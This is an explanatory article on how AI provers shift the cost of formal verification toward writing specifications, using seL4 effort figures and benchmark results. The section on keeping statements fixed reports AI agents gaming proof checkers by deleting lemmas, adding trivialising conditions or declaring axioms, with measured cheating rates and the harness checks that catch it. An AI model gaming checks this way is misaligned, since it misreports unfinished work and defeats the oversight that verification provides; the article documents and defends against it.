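# Specification Writing as the Remaining Cost of Formal Verification When AI Finds the Proofs

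## The parts of a verified system: specification, code, invariants, proof and assumptions

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program, a circuit or a protocol behaves as a written description requires. It has roots in the 1960s and starts from the observation that a program is a mathematical object. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis explain in their *Turing Lecture* that a program's behaviour can be well defined even when it defies intuition, so one can state theorems about it and try to prove them. Testing compares a program's results with the expected ones for some inputs, while a proof covers every input.

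Such proofs used to take specialists years. AI systems now find many of them. How much work is left for people depends on which parts of a verified system a machine can check.

In formal verification, a program is correct when it conforms to its specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what a system must do or must never do. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, in which a correct program has no bugs and a bug is more or less anything a user complains about. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, illustrates the difference with an "increment" function that subtracts one. The function is provably correct because its only specification is that it takes an integer and returns an integer.

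### An example: the largest number in a list

Consider a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the largest. A version of it, Dafny's *maximum.dfy*, comes with Dafny, a programming language that has a verifier built in. Call the list a, its length n, its elements a[0] to a[n−1], and the result m. The specification has a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and two postconditions, which the function must deliver:

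- Precondition: the list is not empty (n ≥ 1).
- First postcondition: m is in the list (m = a[i] for some i from 0 to n−1).
- Second postcondition: no element exceeds m (a[i] ≤ m for every i from 0 to n−1).

None of this prescribes a method. The code does that:

```
m := a[0]
k := 1
while k < n:
    if a[k] > m then m := a[k]
    k := k + 1
return m
```

The loop makes the proof difficult because it may run once or a billion times, depending on the list. The standard solution is an invariant, a fact that holds at every step of a loop or of a system's execution, so that one argument can cover all the steps. Here the invariant is that k is between 1 and n, and that m is the largest of the first k elements. The proof then has three steps.

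1. Start. Before the first pass, k is 1 and m is a[0]. The largest of one element is that element.
2. Preservation. Suppose the invariant holds and k < n. If a[k] is greater than m, the code sets m to a[k], which now exceeds everything before it. Otherwise m stays as it was and is at least a[k]. Either way m is the largest of the first k+1 elements, and after k goes up by one the invariant holds again.
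3. End. The loop stops when k is no longer below n. Since the invariant keeps k from passing n, k equals n, and "the largest of the first k elements" has become "the largest of the whole list". Both postconditions follow.

Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, give the general rule. Write {P} C {Q} for "if P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, Q holds afterwards". Then

{P} Init {Inv} and {Inv ∧ ¬Exit} Body {Inv} together give {P} loop {Inv ∧ Exit}.

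The rule applies only to loops that finish, so termination needs a separate argument. This loop finishes because n − k shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero.

Finding the invariant takes more thought than checking it. "m is in the list" is true throughout, but at the end it yields only the first postcondition. "No element of the list exceeds m" would finish the proof, but for most lists it is false at the start. The proof needs a fact that is true throughout and yields the remaining postcondition at the end. According to Furia and colleagues, people tend to find such a fact by generalising the postcondition, which here means replacing n in the specification with k. Small omissions can also make a proof fail. *Getting Started with Dafny*, Dafny's tutorial, shows a loop that counts up to n with the sole invariant that the counter is not negative. The verifier cannot establish that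 the counter ends at n, because the invariant does not rule out a value greater than n.

### What checks each part

A verified system rests on a proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. It checks each step mechanically, without needing to know why anyone chose that step. De Moura (2026), the creator of the proof system Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a few thousand lines of code should be enough for a checker, few enough for people to audit completely. Nothing that produces the proofs then needs to be trusted. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that this includes language models, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

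When the checker checks the proof, it also checks the code and the invariant. If the programmer had typed "<" instead of ">" in the comparison, the preservation step would fail. A false invariant fails at the start or at preservation, and one that is too weak fails at the end. The result is the same whether the invariant came from a textbook, a guess or a machine.

No such mechanism checks the specification. Suppose the numbers are 64-bit integers and the writer forgets the first postcondition, requiring only that no element exceed the result. A function that ignores its input and always returns 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest such integer, meets this specification. Its proof is shorter than the proof of a correct function because it has no loop and needs no invariant, and the checker accepts the proof because it is valid. (Where integers have no upper limit, as in Dafny, no constant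 meets the specification, but a function that returns the true maximum plus one does.) Goldweber, Yu and colleagues give a similar example for sorting in *IronSpec*, where a function that always returns the empty list meets a specification that requires only an ordered output. They argue that nobody can prove a specification correct, because it expresses what a developer intended, and intentions are not formal objects.

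In specification testing, a sound specification accepts every correct behaviour, and a complete one rejects every incorrect behaviour. The weakened version above is sound but incomplete. Requiring a positive result would make the original unsound, because no answer would be acceptable for a list of negative numbers. Unsoundness is usually noticed because the proof fails for correct code, whereas a proof against an incomplete specification can still succeed. If the precondition required a list with fewer than zero elements, any code would satisfy the specification, and the theorem would be vacuous, meaning it is true only because its precondition can never be met.

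Tools can help check a specification. Dafny's sample file contains a proof that any two numbers satisfying both postconditions are equal, because each is in the list and at least as large as everything in it. The specification therefore allows only one result for a given list. The same argument works if the inequality in the second postcondition is reversed, but the specification then describes the smallest number, so someone has to know which of the two was wanted. For larger systems, even proving that the specification allows only one result is hard, and Emerson and colleagues report no consensus on what makes requirements complete.

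A missing postcondition is easier to discover when the function is part of a larger verified program. For example, an auction program might use the function to pick the winning bid, and its own specification might require the winning price to be one that somebody offered. Dafny verifies each method using only the pre- and postconditions of the methods it calls, not their code. If the first postcondition is missing, the auction's proof fails and the programmer discovers the gap. The description of the largest-number function is then an intermediate specification, a statement about one function or layer that a larger proof uses and so checks. The top-level theorem is the final statement that a project proves and the one its users rely on, and no further proof uses it.

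seL4, an operating-system kernel with one of the best-known proofs, has several such theorems. One is that the C code behaves exactly as the kernel's specification describes. Others concern security, for instance that an application cannot modify data without authorisation. Its developers concede that users may expect things of the kernel that no theorem captures. They also keep a test suite for the verified code, partly to confirm that the specified interface is the one they meant to build.

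### Assumptions and the trusted base

Every proof relies on things it does not prove, such as the correctness of the checker, the model of the hardware and the language runtime. Together, these make up the trusted base. The proof about the largest number implicitly assumes that no other process alters the list while the loop runs and that the compiler translates the code correctly.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a long and unusually explicit list of assumptions. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of kernel start-up code are correct, that hardware works as modelled, and that attached devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. For some seL4 configurations, the compiler does not have to be trusted because a separate tool verifies its output. The project's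 record suggests that these limits matter in practice. The project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware.

VeriBetrFS, a verified storage system, uses one file extension for trusted specifications and assumptions and another for the code and proofs that the verifier checks against them. One of its assumptions is that a corrupted disk block never has a valid checksum. Programmers can also introduce assumptions in the middle of a proof. In Verus, a verifier for Rust, they can write an "assume" statement or exempt a function from checking, according to Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components*, and the final result then depends on those lines being right.

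The trusted base also includes the checker, though it is probably the least worrying part. Several teams have written independent checkers for Lean, and Lean (2026) hosts them side by side so that disagreements expose bugs. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones. For these risky cases, it describes a tool that rebuilds a submitted proof in isolation and then confirms that it proves a statement a person wrote beforehand in a separate file. The remaining risks include a mistake in that statement.

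### How three families of tools divide the labour

With a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the user writes both the statement and the proof, and the program checks them (van Doorn, 2024, *The internals of Lean*). In practice, users write proofs with commands called tactics, such as "split into cases" or "simplify", rather than spelling out every logical step. Each tactic generates a piece of proof for the checker. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted. For the largest-number function, a user would state the theorem, state the invariant as a lemma about the first k elements, and prove the lemma by induction on k. Because the person supplies most of the ideas, this is where a system that finds proofs can take over the most work.

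A program verifier, such as Dafny, Verus or Frama-C, works from code that the programmer has annotated with preconditions, postconditions and invariants. It turns these into logical formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to a solver, a program that can decide many formulas about arithmetic and data structures automatically. For the largest-number function, the solver carries out all three proof steps. On other programs it can fail to prove true statements, and the programmer has to add hints. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 14 experienced Dafny users, reproduces a small discount calculation in which the solver cannot show that a price times a factor between 0 and 1 is non-negative until someone adds a line about the sign of a product. The same method also lacks a postcondition keeping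 the result from exceeding the original price, but the verifier reports only the failed proof, not the missing postcondition. Users also have to trust the verifier, which is itself a large program, and the developers of Verus do not intend to verify Verus.

A model checker needs no hand-written proof because it decides whether a property holds by exploring a system's possible states. The person describes the system as states and transitions and writes the property, often in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until" for describing what happens over time. "Processes 1 and 2 are never both in their critical sections" becomes G ¬(C₁ ∧ C₂), where G means "always". If the property fails, the tool usually returns a counterexample, a run of the system that leads to the failure. The obstacle is the number of states, since ten processes with ten states each can have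 ten billion combinations. A machine could try the largest-number function on all 4,680 lists of one to four numbers between 0 and 7, but this would not establish whether it works on longer lists. Chip designers use similar tools on hardware assertions, which are properties of a circuit's signals over clock cycles, usually written in the language SystemVerilog. Lightweight formal methods also use exhaustive search, with people writing partial specifications and exploring them mechanically without proving the full system correct.

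### Four kinds of work

The work in a verification project falls into four categories. Proof search is finding the steps that prove a given statement. Invariant discovery is finding the intermediate facts that the proof needs, and it includes writing intermediate specifications, because the larger proof tests them in much the same way. A machine can check both kinds of work, though its result is sometimes unclear. Dafny's tutorial warns that a failed verification may mean that the code and specification disagree, or only that the solver couldn't find a proof, and that it can be difficult to tell which.

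Specification writing is deciding what the top-level theorem and its assumptions should be and stating them formally. A specification can be a program instead of logical formulas. De Moura recommends using a slow program that is obviously right as the specification for a fast one. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list can be specified by one that sorts the list and takes the last element. The reader must then trust the sorting program, which is reasonable if it is easier to judge than two postconditions.

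Review means reading the specification and the assumptions and judging whether they match what people want. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is hopeful about review and gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof of hundreds of pages. A person who checks the formal statement can leave the proof to the machine. Miranda adds that the reviewer must also understand the definitions and assumptions behind the statement, and for a system like seL4 those are far longer than a line. Mugnier and colleagues found that code review and ordinary tests were among the few chances their interviewees had to catch errors in a specification, since the verifier does not flag them.

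## Where the effort went before AI, and the argument that specification is what remains

The seL4 project is one of the few verification projects that recorded how long each kind of work took. It finished its main proof in 2009, long before language models could write proofs, so its records show how much effort verification took when people did all of it.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and a proof of about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. The designers had first spent about two person-years on a Haskell prototype to work out how the kernel should operate, and writing the C then took only two months.

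### What the seL4 proof cost

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each system call does but not how. Its scheduler, for example, may pick any thread that is ready to run. The intermediate description is the executable specification, which a tool translates from the Haskell prototype. It also states how, and has the scheduler search queues in order of priority. The most detailed description is the C code. A refinement proof shows that a more detailed description allows only behavior that the less detailed one also allows. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Together, these proofs give the top-level theorem, that the C code refines the abstract specification.

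The abstract specification took about 4 person-months and runs to 4,900 lines. The upper refinement proof took 8 person-years and the lower one just under 3, for a total of about 11 person-years specific to this kernel. The other 9 person-years went into a formal definition of C, proof tools and libraries, much of which later projects could reuse.

People often quote the larger totals for seL4. Kleppmann divides 20 person-years by the length of the code and gets half a person-day per line. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post on misleading statistics in the field, criticizes this practice. Only 165,000 of the 200,000 lines of proof were written by hand, and only 11 of the 20 person-years went into seL4 itself.

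Even the figure of 11 person-years is approximate. Klein (2014), a later account of the project, separates effort that the team counted week by week from "rough, conservative estimates", and every figure for the original correctness proof is an estimate. The slides for *Large-scale proof and libraries in Isabelle/HOL* (Klein, 2010) give 12 person-years for the kernel proof and 10 for the frameworks. The difference hardly matters, because the proof took more than thirty times as much effort as the specification.

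Proof also makes up most of CompCert, a verified C compiler. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) reports that of its 42,000 lines, about 32,000 are proof, 4,000 define the meaning of the languages it translates between, and 6,000 are the compiler itself.

### Why invariants were so expensive

Klein and colleagues report that 80% of the effort in the upper refinement went into establishing invariants. The whole project needed more than 150 of them. Some are simple, such as the invariant that no kernel object sits at address 0. Others connect distant parts of memory. For example, a "reply capability" is a single-use permission to answer a waiting thread, and one invariant requires that every reply capability refer to a thread that is waiting for a reply.

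Stating that fact takes one sentence, but proving it requires showing that no operation in the kernel can break it, including operations unrelated to replies. When the team added reply capabilities to a kernel whose upper refinement it had already proved, the change touched less than 5% of the code but broke existing invariants, and re-verification took about a person-year.

Within each of three large Isabelle projects, including seL4, the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of its statement, so a statement twice as large needed about four times as much proof. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray et al., 2015) found this by examining 15,018 lemmas, the smaller theorems from which a large proof is assembled, with about 215,000 lines of proof between them.

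*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* offers an intuitive reason. The work of preserving an invariant depends on how much state can affect it and how much code can change that state, and both grow with the system. Engineers usually address this by dividing the system into modules. If the effort for a specification of size S is proportional to S², then k independent modules of size S/k take effort proportional to k × (S/k)² = S²/k, so five modules would cut the effort to a fifth. But real modules are never fully independent, and in seL4 almost everything is connected to everything else.

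Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the square law measures a statement's size by the number of distinct definitions a lemma mentions, and that the relationship is usually much weaker unless one discounts definitions the proof never uses. A follow-up study of an archive of Isabelle proofs found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, though software verification was well represented among those that fit. The law may also not hold for whole systems, since a lemma is much smaller than a kernel's specification. Still, the same group found that effort rises in proportion to proof length. If their results carry over to whole systems, automating the proofs would remove the part of the effort that grows fastest, and the saving should be greater for systems larger than seL4.

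### A cost formula, worked with the seL4 figures

The four kinds of work give a simple sum:

total cost = specification + invariants + proof search + review

For seL4, specification took 4 person-months (0.33 person-years). Invariants took 80% of the 8 person-years spent on the upper refinement, or 6.4 person-years. The remaining 1.6 person-years of that refinement and the 3 spent on the lower one can serve as an estimate for proof search, a total of 4.6 person-years. The project recorded no separate figure for review, and without one the overall total is 11.3 person-years.

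If AI takes over proof search but people still do all the invariant work, human effort falls by about 41%, to 6.7 person-years. If AI also takes over the invariants, only the 4 months of specification remain, a 34-fold reduction. How much effort an AI prover saves therefore depends largely on whether it can also handle invariants.

(The 80% does not apply to all 11 person-years, because the team's method let it avoid proving invariants on the C code. Applying it to the whole would make the first saving look like only a fifth.)

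The 34-fold figure is fragile because its denominator is very small. The table shows how the figure changes depending on what counts as human work. The allowances for review and specification repair are assumptions, since nobody measured either.

| What stays with people | Before (person-years) | After (person-years) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and all invariant work | 11.3 | 6.7 | 1.7-fold |
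| Specification only | 11.3 | 0.33 | 34-fold |
| Specification, plus a review that takes as long as writing it | 11.7 | 0.67 | 17.5-fold |
| Specification, plus a tenth of the upper refinement as specification repair | 11.3 | 1.1 | 10-fold |
| Specification and the Haskell prototype | 13.3 | 2.3 | 5.7-fold |
| Specification, frameworks and tools | 20.3 | 9.3 | 2.2-fold |

The top row is probably too pessimistic, because "establishing" an invariant includes proving that every operation preserves it, which is proof search. Klein and colleagues report that invariants about the types of objects were usually simple to state, and that their tools could prove preservation automatically for large parts of the code. Most of the effort went into invariants specific to seL4's algorithms. The records do not separate the time spent thinking of invariants from the time spent proving them, so the 6.4 person-years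 are an upper limit on the time spent thinking of them.

The 34-fold row is off in the other direction, because the specification was not finished after four months. The upper refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them to fix bugs and the rest to make the proof easier. Klein's slides list about 150 bugs in the specification, out of 460 in the whole project. A machine attempting the same proof would also run into these mismatches, probably sooner. Someone would still have to decide each time whether the specification or the design was wrong, and in seL4 the time spent on those decisions is included in the proof effort.

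Specification work continued after 2009. Klein's 2014 account adds 4.1 person-years for security theorems, including one that secrets do not leak between separated parts of a system. The original abstract specification could not support that theorem because it left some choices open, and an implementation might make those choices depend on a secret. Removing the open choices and updating the existing proofs took about 1.5 person-years.

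It is debatable whether the sum should include the Haskell prototype. The prototype was a design tool, and the project would have needed a design anyway. But the team also used it to settle much of what the kernel should do, and without this stage they could hardly have written the abstract specification in four months.

### The argument that specification remains

Kleppmann expects the hard part to become defining the specification correctly, so that the proved properties are the ones people care about. He regards this as progress because writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. The seL4 figures support him, even with a generous allowance for repairs. He also notes that for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. If that changes, many more systems will be worth verifying, and each will need a specification,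 so total specification work could rise even as each project becomes cheaper.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura argues that specification becomes "the core engineering discipline". Writing a specification forces engineers to decide what a system must do and what can go wrong, which he thinks was always the real work. He thinks it is easier than writing an optimised implementation. But part of the work is not technical, because somebody has to decide what "correct" means for a voting system or a medical device, and a formal specification only makes that decision visible.

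*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about checking proofs in mathematics. The essay responds to a benchmark of how well language models judge proofs written in ordinary prose, which took over 1,000 hours of expert grading. Miranda considers this effort misplaced because Lean can check a formal proof without a human judge. People would then need to judge only whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

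Miranda calls writing the statement the bottleneck. Kleppmann acknowledges that specifications take expertise and careful thought, but stresses that they are much quicker to write than proofs. Both can be right, because specification can become the step that limits output once the other steps take little effort, even if it was always far quicker than proof. In the seL4 calculation, specification goes from 3% of the human effort to all of it, although the time it takes stays the same.

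Some evidence suggests that specification can itself be slow and difficult. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a difficult piece of modern mathematics in Lean, where a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem. In software, Donaldson, who spent twelve years working mainly on formal methods, found specifications harder than Anthony Hall had suggested. Hall argued in a well-known 1990 article that the mathematics of specification is easy enough for any practising engineer.

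seL4 is also a favourable case. It belongs to an established family of kernels, so its designers began with a fairly clear idea of the interface they wanted, whereas many systems have no agreed specification to start from. And the cost of trusting a specification may not fall with the cost of proving things about it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which is otherwise enthusiastic about combining AI with proof checkers, notes that generative AI has made candidate proofs cheaper to produce but has not, by itself, made them cheaper to trust.

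### Other candidates for what remains

In *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, the research company Galois agrees that AI makes proofs abundant but identifies a different remaining problem, a "Formal Babel" in which proofs rarely fit together. Proving anything about a C program requires a semantics for C, a mathematical definition of what each construct in the language does. Researchers have produced dozens of incompatible ones. If two teams verify two components against different definitions of C, their theorems do not combine into a theorem about the whole system. Galois therefore wants one extensible semantics for each major language, compilers that come with proofs, and common foundations for verification tools.

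The seL4 figures give this view considerable support. Frameworks and tools took 9 person-years, 27 times the effort of the abstract specification. If people still had to do all that work, AI proofs would only roughly halve the total. But the work need not be repeated. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years, partly because the frameworks already existed. Unlike a specification, which serves one system, a good semantics can serve every program in its language if other teams adopt it, but Galois complains that they often do not.

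A semantics is a specification of a language rather than a program, so Galois' point partly extends the argument about specification. A semantics also differs from a program's specification in how far a machine can check it. When the seL4 team verified the compiler's output, it found small mismatches between its own definition of C and the compiler's, none of them serious. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain that the top-level theorem then no longer relied on the C semantics being right, because the larger proof checked it. No lower-level proof checks the processor model, so it stays in the trusted base.

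Some systems need a semantics before anyone can write a specification for them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that for systems that run several processes at once, researchers lack frameworks even for reasoning about the properties they would want to verify. It gives this as the reason the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified.

Tools are another candidate for the remaining bottleneck, and de Moura's essay offers support for both tools and specification. It describes an experiment in which Claude, a general-purpose language model, converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for inputs below about a gigabyte. De Moura concludes that the verification platform (its feedback, automation and library of existing results) is now the barrier, rather than AI capability. But the zlib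 theorem also illustrates his other claim, about specification. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, so it does not establish that the compressed data is smaller or in zlib's format. The library's tests covered some of this, but a better platform would not by itself have produced the missing statements.

Donaldson gives more everyday examples of trouble with tools. In verifiers that rely on solvers, renaming a variable can break a proof that used to succeed. Engineers on Amazon's verified authorisation engine reported that such brittleness delayed deployments. The company behind Coverity, a commercial bug-finding tool, found that reading its customers' many dialects of C was a major obstacle. AI agents can plausibly do much of this repair and integration work. Donaldson says these obstacles existed before the recent advances and that some now look rather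 different.

Engineering culture is not in the cost formula, since it affects whether a project starts. Kleppmann suspects that it will soon be the limiting factor, because people will have to realise that verification has become practical. At the seL4 Summit (2026), Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, blamed limited adoption on a history of over-promising, tools that barely work together, and researchers who stay in the laboratory instead of supporting customers. The abstract for a summit panel on certification describes a deadlock: companies will not invest in the technology without a market, the market will not develop until authorities require verification, and authorities will not require it until the technology matures.

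Institutions can also directly add work. June Andronick, who worked on the original seL4 proof, told the summit that the draft European security standard for operating systems had not mentioned formal verification. Under that draft, the makers of a verified kernel would still have had to provide weaker evidence, for instance by running a code analyser to check for memory errors that their proof already excluded. Andronick submitted three additions that recognise proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality. These have been accepted, although the text is not yet final.

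## Proof search: how much of it AI now does

Proof search took perhaps 4.6 of the 11.3 person-years counted for seL4. A general-purpose coding agent can now prove most of the statements people give it about verified systems, and for some libraries it proves all of them. It still fails on the largest proofs when nobody has written down the intermediate steps.

### How an agent proves a statement

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes an unusually simple setup in which Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding agent, runs inside a harness. The harness is a program that limits what the agent may do and passes its work to the proof assistant Rocq. The process has four steps for each lemma.

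1. The harness gives the agent the lemma's name. The agent opens the source file and reads the statement, the definitions behind it and the earlier lemmas.
2. The agent writes a proof into the file as a series of tactics.
3. Rocq checks the proof one step at a time. If every step succeeds, the harness records the lemma as proved.
4. If a step fails, the harness returns the line number, the error message and the goal that was still open. The agent revises the proof and tries again, up to 30 times.

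When proving "if P and Q, then Q and P", an agent might mistakenly use the assumption P where it needs to prove Q. Rocq rejects that step, and the harness reports the line and the open goal, Q, which the agent can use to fix the error. Some tactics run forever instead of failing, so the harness stops any that takes more than five minutes and reports the timeout.

Proof search can succeed despite many failed attempts. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoRocq, an agent that works one tactic at a time and can search Rocq's libraries for useful facts. One of its lemmas, which comes from a C program, amounts to saying that a whole number between −9 and 10 whose square is at least 100 must be 10, since the others have squares of at most 81. AutoRocq proved it in under three minutes after trying 59 tactics, of which 48 failed. A Rocq expert needed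 20 minutes.

Earlier systems prescribed how to build a proof, for instance by splitting a goal into parts in a set way. Strong models seem to do better without such rules. In *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) compared a general coding agent with their own Verus agent, which chose among more than 16 specialised helpers. The custom agent raised the success rate of o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 17% to 41%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%. Part of that drop may be because the custom agent had to stop after 20 minutes or 20 steps and the general one did not.

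### Why the statement has to stay fixed

The checker rejects wrong steps, as Kleppmann pointed out, so AutoRocq's 48 failed tactics do not appear in the finished proof. This safeguard works only while the statement stays as its author wrote it. An agent that can edit the file can also satisfy the checker by deleting the lemma, adding a condition that makes it trivial, or declaring it an axiom. Rocq will accept the resulting file because nothing in it is invalid. Kan and colleagues' harness therefore confirms that every target lemma is still present and unchanged, and blocks commands that accept a lemma without proof.

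Agents do take these shortcuts. Yang and colleagues told their agents not to cheat, but without a tool that checked for it, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. When the agents could check their own work with such a tool, every rate fell below 1.5%. Newer models still try to cheat. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whole Lean projects, the grader had rejected GPT-5.5's proofs as cheating for 14% of the specifications the model left unproved at its highest reasoning setting.

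The protection comes from mechanical checks. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) compares each theorem with its original text, rechecks it in the original environment, and uses Lean to list the axioms the proof depends on. Ye and colleagues copy only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh version of the project before grading.

The task is harder when the statement is wrong and should change. One lemma in Atmosphere, an operating system written in Rust, stated that after you remove the first element of any non-empty sequence, the rest does not contain that element. This is false for [1, 1]. After several rejected proofs, Sonnet 4.5 found this counterexample and proposed requiring that the sequence have no duplicates. Yang and colleagues report that it suggested changes to five lemmas in the same file and that human experts confirmed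 all five.

This repair is formally the same kind of edit as a cheat, since both add a condition that makes the lemma easier to prove. A tool that compares texts cannot tell them apart, so someone has to decide whether the weaker lemma is still the one the project needs. When the lemma is part of a larger proof, though, that proof will fail if the lemma has become too weak.

An agent can also report a false statement without editing it. Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, tries to disprove statements that look wrong. In an example from Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, it refutes a statement about a short program by giving a list of five numbers for which the statement fails. The developer then knows that either the program or the specification is wrong, but not which. Refutation does not help with an incomplete specification, because the prover proves it.

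### Results on existing software

Kan and colleagues tested their agent on Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. An Iris lemma can take an expert days to prove. They removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules, kept the statements, and let the agent run unattended with Claude Opus 4.7 for about 16 days. It proved every lemma, 79% of them on the first attempt, and needed at most 28 retries for any one lemma.

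The agent also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of parts of Rust's standard library, and all 318 in a library about regular languages, where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

Iris is public, so the original proofs may have been in the model's training data. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, the agent's proofs differ from the originals. The agent also proved all 72 lemmas they gave it that nobody had yet ported from Rocq to Lean. That test is less independent than it sounds, because Rocq proofs of the same material already existed.

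Yang and colleagues have better evidence against memorisation. Their benchmark contains 849 tasks from eight systems verified with Verus, including operating systems, storage systems and a memory allocator. Each task is one function or lemma in a single file, with everything it depends on but no proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks. One of the systems, Atmosphere, was not yet public when the model was trained, and Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from it. OpenAI's o4-mini, released seven months before Opus 4.5, proved 17% of the full set with the same kind of agent. Sonnet 4.5 also completed 33 proofs that Atmosphere's developers had not finished.

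AutoRocq had much lower success rates, proving 30.9% of 641 lemmas from C programs and 12 of 60 lemmas about the Linux kernel. It ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. Tu and colleagues also do not know whether all of the 641 can be proved, because a language model proposed the loop invariants behind them, and testing can show that an invariant is wrong but not that it is right. Newer systems do far better on Rocq proofs in general. *RAIN* (2026) reports success rates above 90% on several benchmarks and finds that general coding agents also perform very well.

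Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (2026), asked models to write a short Lean program for a given specification and then prove it correct. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15.3% of the 189 tasks in *Verina* (2025), a benchmark of small programs, and GPT-5.1 succeeded on 18.5%. Each model succeeded on only one of the 153 tasks in VeriBench, a harder benchmark. Some programs failed to compile or failed their tests. Of its Verina programs that passed the tests, Claude proved 20% correct and GPT-5.1 proved 26%.

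These rates probably understate what AI could do at the time. In *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, Shanker (2025) reports that Aristotle had already settled 183 of the same 189 tasks, with 160 proofs and 23 refutations. The comparison is imperfect because Amrollahi and colleagues made each model prove its own code correct. But they also used fixed prompts and short replies, whereas a coding agent can search libraries and test parts of a proof. They concede that most of the unproved programs were likely correct and that a stronger prover would shrink the gap, but they object that the models delivered code without proof that it works.

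### What people had already supplied

In nearly all these tests, people had written or approved the statement to prove. The exception is AutoRocq's set of lemmas from C programs, which software generated partly from loop invariants that a language model had proposed. In most of the tests, people had also split the system into pieces small enough to prove. The table shows how much help each result depended on.

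| Test | Best result | What the agent started with |
|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues, Iris | 4,257 of 4,257 lemmas | Every lemma's statement, in order |
| Yang and colleagues, standard tasks | 94% of 849 | The statement, and statements of the helper lemmas |
| Yang and colleagues, helper lemmas removed | 87% of 460 | The statement and the definitions it relies on |
| Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *SeVerus* | 52 of 60 main results | The statement, the code and each function's specification |
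| Ye and colleagues, code supplied | 25 of 43 whole projects | The code and all specifications |

How finely a proof is split into lemmas affects how often AI can complete it. The Lean version of Iris divides the same material into 72 lemmas where the Rocq version has 49, and the agent proved 90% of the smaller Lean lemmas on the first attempt, compared with 76% of the Rocq ones. The two proof assistants differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. When Yang and colleagues removed the helper lemmas from the 460 tasks that had them, Opus 4.5's success rate fell only from 92% to 87%, but Sonnet 4.5's fell from 71% to 57%. On the hardest project, a controller for Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, Opus 4.5 completed only 41% of the tasks.

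Silva and colleagues examined this more closely in November 2026 with newer models. They took finished Verus projects and turned each main result into a series of levels that remove progressively more of the original proof. The first level removes the proof of one lemma, and the last removes all the helper lemmas, including their statements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol solved the last level in 52 of 60 series, yet it succeeded more often than not on only 35% of all levels.

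The two figures are consistent because a few very long proofs contain most of the levels. GPT-6 Sol solved every series with fewer than 50 levels, and all eight that it failed to finish had at least 86. The longest is a proof that four Kubernetes controllers sharing a cluster are safe and eventually settle into a stable state. The original proof uses 655 lemmas, and GPT-6 Sol got reliably through only 23 of the 894 levels. Each attempt had a spending cap, but the cheaper GPT-6 Luna never reached it and failed at similar points, so the cap is probably not the main reason for the failures.

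When GPT-6 Sol succeeded, it usually divided the proof in its own way. Only 11% of the removed lemma statements reappeared in its solutions. In about half the tasks it wrote entirely different lemmas, and in a third it needed no new ones. Models can therefore split up the proof of a single theorem, at least up to a certain size.

Yang and colleagues caution that although models can prove most individual functions given a good specification, "we have no evidence that they are good at" breaking a project's overall goal into the right specification for each function and a manageable set of lemmas, while also fixing bugs in the code. The results from Silva and colleagues provide some evidence about the lemmas but none about the specifications, because every function kept its original specification even at the hardest level.

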